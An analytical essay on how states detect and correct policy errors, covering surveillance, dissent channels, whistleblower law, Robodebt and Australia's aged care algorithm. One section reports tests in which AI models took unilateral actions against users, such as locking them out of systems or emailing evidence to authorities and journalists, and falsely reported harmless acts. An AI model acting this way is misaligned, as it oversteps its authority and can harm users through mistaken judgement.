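The arithmetic of rare events applies to a search for a few dangerous individuals, but it matters much less to a ruler who wants to know whether a policy is failing, because widespread discontent is not rare. Suppose 300,000 of the million people are unhappy with the government. A system that is 99 per cent accurate flags 297,000 of them and 7,000 of the others. About 98 per cent of its flags are right, and its total of 304,000 is very close to the true number.

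Now suppose that half of the unhappy people hide it so well that they look just like contented people. The system finds 148,500 of the 150,000 who show their feelings and flags 8,500 of the 850,000 who appear content. It reports 157,000 unhappy people, a little over half the real number. If it read the visible signs perfectly, it would report 150,000, which is further from the truth. Doubling the figure would be no safer than Tan Zhenlin's discount on the 1958 harvest claims, because the ruler does not know how many people are hiding their unhappiness, and the share will be highest where people are most afraid.

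Better AI helps with this part of the problem only if it removes people's reasons for distorting information. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe several of these reasons. Local officials hide incidents when the central government demands stability and invent threats when it demands vigilance. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red, which restricted their movements under pandemic rules, to stop them travelling to a protest about their savings. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have mistaken angry savers for a health risk. As with the harvest reports, replacing local officials with AI would remove the career motive for distortion, which Anastasopoulos and Lian treat as permanent. Companies that sell surveillance systems would still have reason to exaggerate how well their products work.

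Citizens would also still have reason to hide. Once people know which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, and the signal loses its value. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. More capable AI could notice new slang within hours and retrain itself every night, so it would probably catch more people who disguise what they write than today's systems do.

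An AI-run state could also listen where people now speak freely, such as in private messages and conversations at home. At first, this would give the ruler honest information. But Gehlbach and colleagues assume that under heavy repression people guard their words even with old friends. People who come to believe that a machine hears everything will have reason to do the same with their families.

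## Officials who object: dissent channels, whistleblowing and refusal

Officials know things that citizens could not tell a ruler even if they spoke freely. A caseworker who sees hundreds of files may notice that a rule excludes the wrong people long before any of those people works out why they were refused. An official who objects is what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, but one inside the government.

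Before an official's warning can change anything, the official must notice the mistake, have someone to tell and expect to keep his job afterwards. The recipient must also have a duty to answer, or the warning may achieve nothing, as staff who doubted Australia's Robodebt scheme discovered. In the 1970s the American federal government set up two systems meant to meet these conditions. Diplomats use one to argue that a policy is wrong, and federal employees in general use the other to report lawbreaking, waste or danger.

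### The Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of American diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives the number of signers as 20, while Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* gives it as more than 50. The letter leaked, and President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers at once, but nobody fired them.

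In February 1971 the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", but it did not specify who should receive the statement or what should happen next. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, wanted an office with a duty to respond. In April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and gave that duty to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's own advisers.

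The State Department promises "serious, high-level review, and response" to any American citizen working for the department or its aid agency who uses its Dissent Channel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. Under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, messages must concern the substance of foreign policy, and officials must protect the writers' identities. For example, when a diplomat used the channel to write about the control and release of unclassified documents, the State Department (1973) answered that it had sent copies to the Secretary, the Legal Adviser and the chairman of the Open Forum, among others, and named the person who would coordinate a full reply.

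An early *Dissent Message* from the U.S. Embassy in Belgrade warned that consistent distortion of reporting from Vietnam made it doubtful that the department could base any decision on it. This was the same problem as with the Chinese harvest figures, and an officer stationed in another country could raise it without going through the people who wrote the reports.

It is hard to say how much effect such messages have had. The department's archive holds 404 of them, and officers sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017. Berndt and Holzer write that messages have prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables and won their senders meetings with the Secretary. But both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel. Outsiders cannot check the claim because the recent messages remain secret.

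Two well-known cases are less encouraging. In April 1971 staff at the American consulate in Dhaka condemned the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh and urged their government to act. The consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed the message. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), neither he nor Secretary of State William Rogers knew that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between to approach China secretly. The message was accurate and reached the White House, but officials there had other priorities and ignored its appeal. Washington recalled Blood, and his career never recovered.

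In January 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a memo against President Trump's order barring travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, by far the most signatures on any dissent message. The White House press secretary responded that they should "either get with the program or they can go". Courts had already blocked the order when the administration issued a narrower one in March, so little of the change can be credited to the memo.

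Secrecy makes such messages safer to write but also easier to ignore. In 1975 a congressional committee asked for a dissent memo by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticised the handling of a crisis in Cyprus. Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, refused. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he argued that officers would give their best only if their criticism stayed privileged. He had a point, but his refusal also kept Congress from reading what his own staff thought had gone wrong.

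### What whistleblower law protects

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protects federal employees who disclose information they reasonably believe to be evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee can be mistaken, so long as the belief is reasonable. Disagreement with a policy is not enough on its own.

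Suppose the warehouse worker's benefit office operated under this law. A caseworker would be protected if she reported that the office was refusing people whom the rules entitled to help, but not if she complained that the income limit was too harsh. She could go to the agency's inspector general, an internal investigator who reports to both Congress and the head of the agency. If her manager then punished her, the Office of Special Counsel could investigate, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees, could reverse the punishment. *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a critical legal commentary in the National Law Review, points out that Congress wanted both bodies to be free of presidential control.

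Even so, speaking up was risky. In a 2010 survey by the board, about a third of employees who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. These were the employees' own perceptions, and some managers may have had other reasons for what they did, but such perceptions will still influence whether colleagues speak up.

### The chance that somebody speaks

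A simple formula shows how such fears affect what a government learns. Suppose *n* officials are in a position to notice an error. Each notices it with probability *p*, and each one who notices speaks up with probability *q*. A given official therefore raises the error with probability *pq*. If the officials act independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, so the error surfaces with probability

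1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If each of 100 officials has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error and a 5 per cent chance of speaking up after noticing it, each has a 1 per cent chance of raising it. The chance that at least one of them raises it is 63 per cent.

| Situation | Officials (*n*) | Chance of noticing (*p*) | Chance of speaking (*q*) | Chance that the error surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 5% | 63% |
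| A tenth of staff leave | 90 | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| Half of staff leave | 50 | 20% | 5% | 39% |
| Staff are more afraid | 100 | 20% | 1% | 18% |
| Half leave and the rest are more afraid | 50 | 20% | 1% | 10% |

Small layoffs do little harm if they fall at random, but far more if they remove the people who speak up. Suppose that ten of the 100 officials are outspoken, with a 41 per cent chance of raising a problem they notice, and that the other 90 have a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, and the error surfaces about 65 per cent of the time. If a minister dismisses the ten outspoken officials, the chance that the error surfaces falls to 16 per cent.

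Assuming that officials catch errors independently of one another usually overstates how many errors surface, because officials read the same briefings and may share a blind spot. If half of all errors are invisible to everyone and each official has a 40 per cent chance of noticing any of the others, the average *p* is still 20 per cent, but only 43 per cent of errors surface. People also take courage from each other, which makes errors more likely to surface, as the 1,000 signatures of 2017 suggest.

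An outsider who sees only the number of complaints cannot tell whether officials are content or afraid. Diplomats sent a record 33 dissent messages in 1977 but only five in one year under President Reagan, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. Many officers said they were afraid to use the dissent channel, but Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service, suggested that the decline might be a sign of success.

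### How much tips detect

The best figures on how much organisations learn from people who speak up come from fraud cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips exposed about a quarter of all cases. Automated transaction monitoring was the first to detect 3 per cent of the frauds.

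These figures have serious limits. ACFE asked each examiner to describe only their largest case, counted only completed investigations with a likely culprit, and could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. It could not count frauds that nobody found. Only 49 per cent of the victims had proactive data monitoring in place, so the 3 per cent is weak evidence of what good software could do if everyone used it. Frauds caught by automated monitoring had typically lasted seven months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. Most people also know that stealing from an employer is wrong, whereas applying a mistaken benefit rule can look like routine work.

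Formal reporting channels seem to help organisations find fraud sooner. Those with a hotline or something similar discovered frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without. Better-run organisations are more likely to have hotlines, though, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

### Weaker protection in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has removed or weakened several protections for American officials who object. Within days of taking office, the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone. *AI in Government*, an essay published that month on Schneier on Security, lists independent inspectors among the guardrails a government needs when it adopts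 AI.

Trump also fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who dropped his lawsuit after an appeals court allowed the removal to take effect. For several months of 2025, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, without giving a reason. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that little remains of the 1935 precedent on which the independence of such agencies rested. The ruling leaves room for an exception only for agencies that exercise no executive power.

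In February 2026 the government's personnel office issued a rule that affects career staff more directly. It creates a category, Schedule Policy/Career, for an estimated 50,000 employees whose work influences policy. They lose the right to appeal to the board if their agency suspends, demotes or fires them. They can still go to court over discrimination or retaliation, but that is slower and more expensive than an appeal. Their own agencies, not the Office of Special Counsel, will investigate claims that managers retaliated against whistleblowers. About 94 per cent of the more than 40,000 public comments opposed the plan, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

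The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, is suing over OPM's Schedule P/C rule. Justice Connection filed a supporting brief in October, which it described in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights* (2026). The administration has also bypassed the 1978 Act by dismissing career staff citing only the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In June 2026, the full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Wagner reported that Judge Jesse Furman had ruled such firings violated civil service law and the separation of powers.

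Nobody has measured how far these changes have lowered *q*, but employees can see what happens to people who object. *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter* (Mehta, 2026) reports that fifteen Environmental Protection Agency staff told the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) that the agency had unlawfully suspended them for signing a public "declaration of dissent". Their ability to complain shows that the office still functions. In *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*, Baldis, an OSC official, claims some of the best results in the office's history. But a record number of successful complaints could also mean that there was more to complain about.

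### The case against protected dissent

Elected leaders have real grievances against officials who object. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said some employees "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies because they know nothing will happen to them. He also suggested that some pursue policies of their own, but FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* notes that he offered no evidence for this. Still, voters choose the president but not his staff, so an official who quietly delays a lawful order has overruled the voters.

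Officials also leak, as the Cambodia letter showed, and Kissinger believed that the Dhaka staff had written their message to be leaked. A leader who expects to read his staff's objections in a newspaper will discuss less with them. Officials have their own interests to defend, too. In the 1990s, when Congress was cutting the State Department's budget, a relatively large share of dissent messages concerned the department's administration and organisation. Officials may also not know enough to judge a policy. The Dhaka staff, for example, did not know about China.

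Suppose that each of the 100 officials also has a one in a hundred chance of objecting to a sound decision, out of self-interest or misunderstanding. By the same formula, 63 per cent of sound decisions will then provoke an objection, the same share as of bad ones. The ruler therefore learns nothing from the fact that someone has objected, and has to read the objector's argument and check it.

These complaints are strongest against secret obstruction and weakest against channels such as the Dissent Channel, whose users put their reasons in writing and usually go on to carry out the policy. Removing the right of appeal makes both more dangerous, but officials who sign a memo are much easier to punish than those who quietly delay their work.

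### Officials who defer to the machine

A government that keeps its officials but gives them an AI system to consult may also lose their objections through automation bias. This is the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it properly, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the system has raised no alarm.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed problems it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

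Research on government has been less clear. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been warier of algorithms than most because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority's algorithm helped to accuse thousands of innocent parents of fraud.

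How often users defer to an AI system may depend on their workload and on what their managers expect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and fraud detection in countries including the United States and China. It lists poor compliance by users among the features that nullified human oversight, but it relied on public documents and did not measure how often users deferred. One of the six systems is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants. An intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The army said its analysts examined targets independently.

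Automation bias lowers *p* in the formula. If officials who trust the system have a 5 per cent chance of noticing an error instead of 20 per cent, the error surfaces 22 per cent of the time instead of 63, even if no official is afraid or has left. Officials who do notice an error may lack the power to act on it, like the Australian aged care assessors who cannot overrule their algorithm.

### Whether an AI official could object

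A human official's willingness to object depends on courage, savings and trust in colleagues, whereas an AI system's can be changed by whoever controls its training and instructions. Schneier and Sanders (2025) warn in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that a single altered prompt could make an automated welfare programme favour one group over another.

The same control could also make reports more candid. A ruler who wanted bad news could instruct every system to tell him whenever a rule seemed to misfire. The systems would have no careers to protect, so *q* could be close to 100 per cent. But 100 copies of one model might all notice an error or all miss it. In that case, if the chance of noticing is 20 per cent, they would report the error at most 20 per cent of the time, even if *q* were 100 per cent.

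Some models have reported wrongdoing without being asked. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described tests of its model Claude Opus 4 in invented scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong. When testers gave the model control of a computer and told it to act boldly or take initiative, it frequently locked users out of their systems or emailed evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one case it wrote to the American drug regulator about falsified clinical trials. Anthropic warned that such actions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

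Later tests showed that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged a wider range of misconduct in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* and found that reporting rates differed greatly between model families. Prompting the models to act morally raised the rate substantially, while a more complex task or a detailed workflow lowered it. An AI official in a ministry would have complex tasks and a detailed workflow, so its reporting rate would probably be at the low end.

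Models also raise false alarms. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, and used it to test 14 models. Some of the models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following the pattern of a familiar story instead of weighing the harm.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants its models to behave. For now, it wants them to all but rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it thinks their judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. They may still raise concerns with the people they work for, or refuse to take part. Anthropic also wants them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, but a ruler who trained his own models would have no reason to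 keep that instruction.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a core set of laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse orders to break them. They call an agent that will break the law for its principal an "AI henchman", and they consider the danger from such agents greatest in government.

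Such an agent would need to know what the law is. While American courts were still divided over the Article II firings, a system asked to process one would have had to take a side in the constitutional dispute. An agent could pause and refer the question to a court, but that works only while the courts are independent.

Refusing illegal orders also does much less to correct mistakes than to prevent a coup. Most government mistakes are lawful, and a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost any order lawful. China's grain quotas of 1959 were official policy, and a system that refused only illegal orders would have collected the grain.

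## Robodebt: warnings that did not stop an automated scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme was illegal, and government lawyers had warned before it started that it might be. From 2015 to November 2019 it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Staff, journalists, tribunal members and outside lawyers pointed out the mistake, but the government gave up the method only when it had no defence to a case in the Federal Court.

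The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The software did little more than division, so Robodebt shows less about what AI can do than about what happens to reports of an error in a partly automated agency, in a democracy with courts and a free press.

### How averaging turned correct payments into debts

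Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explains that the scheme used an average instead. The system took the earnings an employer had reported to the tax office, divided them evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

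Suppose a labourer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The job ends, and for the next 13 fortnights he draws benefits and truthfully declares that he has no income. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assumes that he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he was out of work.

In a simplified, invented example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut it by A$450. The system calculates that the labourer was overpaid by A$450 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. It bills him for A$5,850 plus the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, a total of A$6,435, although he owes nothing.

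Suppose his neighbour did earn A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while drawing benefits for the last 13. His tax record also shows A$26,000, so the system claims the same debt, this time correctly. Better software could not tell the two men apart from that record, because an annual total does not show when the money was earned. Telling them apart requires payslips or the employer's payroll records.

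In November 2014 Human Services staff tried averaging on cases from the 2010–11 financial year. It produced a debt in 94 per cent of them, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme. The trial measured how many debts the method would raise, but someone would have had to compare those debts with payslips to learn how many were real.

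### Who had to prove what

Human Services had used tax data for years, but only to choose which files to review. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, starting with the largest mismatches. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. A debt could follow only after these steps. At that rate, reviewing the 866,857 mismatches that the department hoped to pursue would have taken about 43 years.

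Robodebt removed officers from most of this work. The system wrote to people, telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure, it averaged their income and raised a debt. This shifted the burden of proof from the state to the people it said owed money. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, an article for the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia, points out that the department had legal powers to obtain the missing documents itself.

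Many people had little chance of proving what they had earned. A letter might concern earnings from five years earlier, although the Human Services website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Some letters never arrived because the department sent them to whatever address it held, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

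From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, while its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. In Deutsch's terms, the department greatly increased the gain on a signal that nobody had checked.

### Warnings before the scheme began

In July 2014, lawyers at Human Services worried that the debt amounts would be inaccurate. They suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a figure, but the official developing the idea thought this would defeat its purpose. An assistant director later told the Royal Commission that staff had agreed that internal reviews and appeals would correct wrong debts. Staff had accepted a weak early check because a later one existed to catch its mistakes.

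In late 2014, Social Services asked its in-house lawyers about the plan, and they replied that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A former director in the department told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a manager in the department, drafted an email saying that neither current policy nor legislation supported the plan. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that the sentence was softened before the email was sent.

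The warning reached a minister in February 2015, when Human Services sent a paper to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, noting that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February he agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March the departments had a draft Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the plan as one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio.

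The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging. Ministers on the committee were unlikely to discover that it would. They met for four to six hours at a time for six to eight weeks. They relied on summaries from the Department of Finance and paid little attention to the attached proposals, so they could not ask about information that had been lost before it reached them.

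### Objections from staff and the public

In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and a help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. She could see this because officers still reviewed files in the scheme's early version. The online version, which followed later that year, was meant to remove as many officers as possible, which also reduced the chance that anyone would notice the problem. Her objection did not stop the full launch in September.

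In December 2016 the tax office wrote to Human Services with concerns about how it was using tax data. By then many press and social media reports described people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. One report concerned a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining the flaw in averaging. An expert who wrote about averaging in 2017 later recalled on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that they had thought the benefits agency could not possibly be using it.

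The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, but kept averaging income. Ministers attacked the critics in the media and insisted that the way of assessing income had not changed. Mark Gladman, a Human Services lawyer, also raised concerns that year, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

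### An inspection that protected the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative in January 2017. He rightly asked whether averaging was legal. Social Services responded with new advice from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or court decision. When the Ombudsman pressed for any earlier advice, the department also sent him the 2014 advice, but falsely explained that Human Services had since changed the plan to address the concerns in it.

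His April 2017 report listed many technical faults but found that the system raised accurate debts based on the information it had. This was correct in one sense, because the system did divide annual earnings properly. But he had checked it against the rules the departments wrote for it, and a check against the labourer's payslips would have given a different answer.

The inquiry did more harm than no inquiry would have. For two years ministers and officials answered critics by pointing to the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his follow-up report in 2019. The department had also hired consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the scheme, but never took delivery of their critical report.

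### Decisions that helped one person at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Some of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove that a person had earned income in a particular fortnight. Human Services complied with each ruling but kept averaging other people's income.

This is a clear example of reversing a wrong decision without removing its cause. If the department disagreed with the tribunal, it should have referred the decisions to Social Services, which could have considered an appeal to get a ruling that applied to everyone. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so people with the same problem could not find out that others had won.

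In mid-2018 Human Services did refer one decision, in which a tribunal member had relied on an article by Professor Carney, a legal academic who had himself sat on the tribunal. Social Services then asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft that arrived in August 2018, the firm advised that the law did not allow the department to work out benefits by averaging. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

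### The Federal Court

In 2019 two people who had received demands took the government to the Federal Court. In March the government's solicitors advised that averaging could not establish a debt in the first case, brought by a claimant named Masterton. Human Services recalculated that debt as zero, hoping the case would end before a judge ruled on averaging. It also followed its solicitors' suggestion to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady.

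The second case, brought by Deanna Amato, was still before the court when the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It then settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government promised refunds in May 2020, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it was bound to lose part of a class action as well.

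The court could bind the departments with a public declaration, though it could not make them honest. They had been able to reword, mislay or argue with every earlier warning. A ruler with a loyal judiciary could have treated the court's declaration the same way.

### Why detection did not lead to correction

The people who could see the error had raised it many times. In the formula for officials who speak up, the chance that the error would surface was close to 100 per cent, so more observers, or AI systems that noticed sooner, would have made little difference. Almost every warning went to people who had reasons not to act on it.

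One reason the warnings did not stop the scheme was that the government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, which depended on averaging. It became clear that the scheme would never save that much, partly because Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but the scheme continued anyway.

The officials' earlier statements also made it harder for them to tell the truth later. To tell the Ombudsman the truth in 2017, Social Services would have had to admit approving the scheme in 2015 against its own lawyers' advice. By 2018 it would also have had to admit misleading the Ombudsman. Putkaradze's advisers, who cannot take back a lie, are in much the same position.

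An AI system drafting the Cabinet proposal would have had no such history to defend, but an official who could leave out a warning could also have instructed the system to do so.

Robodebt is also evidence against trusting officials. They devised automatic averaging and concealed it from Cabinet, and the Royal Commission was dismayed at how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes the Commission's similar criticism of the departments' lawyers, who sought advice to justify the practice. The same departments also employed Taylor, Gladman and the lawyers of 2014. Officials who objected could put their views in writing but had no power to stop the scheme, and most of those who did preferred not to ask whether it was lawful.

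### What later investigations found

The Royal Commission kept one chapter of its report secret to avoid prejudicing investigations. The chapter became public in March 2026. In it, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and other people or allegations to bodies including the federal police, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate, arguing in 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the body found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest concerning one of the six, and recommended a new decision. The new investigation held 35 days of private hearings and obtained new evidence, including admissions.

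The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report, published on 11 March 2026, found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, Scott Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corrupt conduct. It did not ask prosecutors to charge Withnell or Wilson, because their admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

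The two inquiries disagreed most about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he had reason to know the Cabinet proposal was misleading. The later report concluded that he could reasonably rely on his officials, and that if he had asked why the legal advice had changed, they would probably have told him that the departments now understood the plan better. It agreed with many of the criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme, but argued that serious maladministration is often not corruption. This also means that punishing corruption will not prevent most maladministration.

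### How many people, and how much money

Published totals differ because they count different things. *Accountability and justice*, a report written to argue for a Royal Commission, gives about A$1.73 billion in debts raised against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The 433,000 figure is the source of the phrase "over 400,000". About 381,000 of these people had paid some or all of the money, almost A$752 million in total. The Royal Commission gives the same number of people refunded, but a total of A$746 million.

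The Royal Commission also says that the government wrote off A$1.751 billion. This is so close to the total raised that it probably includes the refunded debts, so adding the refunds to it would count them twice. The highest number of people, more than 500,000 victims, comes from the Prime Minister of Australia's press statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which does not explain who they are. That figure may include people who had to answer letters but did not end up with an averaged debt.

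The scheme cost government agencies A$971 million, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, which is more than the amount it had collected and had to return. The 2020 class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation, but Schneider notes that most members received only small sums and many people did not qualify. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to Federal Court approval.

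### Rules on automated decisions since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

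The government made some narrower changes first. By February 2026, officials reported that they had implemented the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman. A proposal to Cabinet must now state whether it needs legislation and include any legal advice on that question, and departments have a duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. These rules address two of the points where the warnings stopped, but they will work less well if officials misdescribe a scheme to the lawyers, as Withnell did to his colleagues.

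Australians still cannot easily find out which government decisions are made by computer. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they used automation, and none had published a policy on it (summarised in IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*). One agency said that it did not use AI without human oversight, while an official document confirmed that a program calculated its fees. Both statements could be true, because a program can calculate fees without AI, just as Robodebt calculated debts without it.

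An amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use automation for decisions that significantly affect people. This begins on 10 December 2026, according to Nifty Computing's *Privacy Act*, a compliance calendar for businesses. These disclosures will probably tell people that a computer was involved, but not whether its decision was right.

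The broader framework does not yet exist. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026 the government named it among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge. Her department was still consulting in September. Meanwhile, a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, proposed letting computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to review. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) describes how the bill passed in August amid official denials about automation.

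On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). It would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracker OPAX. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

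## Australia's aged care algorithm and the assessors who cannot overrule it

Unlike Robodebt, which took officers out of most cases, a newer Australian system for government-funded help at home still uses officials. A trained assessor interviews the older person asking for help, and a program decides how much they will get and how soon. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no general power to override the program's result with their own decision, even when they think the program is wrong.

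### From interview to funding level

The program is the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), run by the federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The department pays outside organisations to assess applicants, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Assessors visit applicants or phone them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that officials told a Senate inquiry a complex case can take three hours and about 24 per cent of assessments happen by phone.

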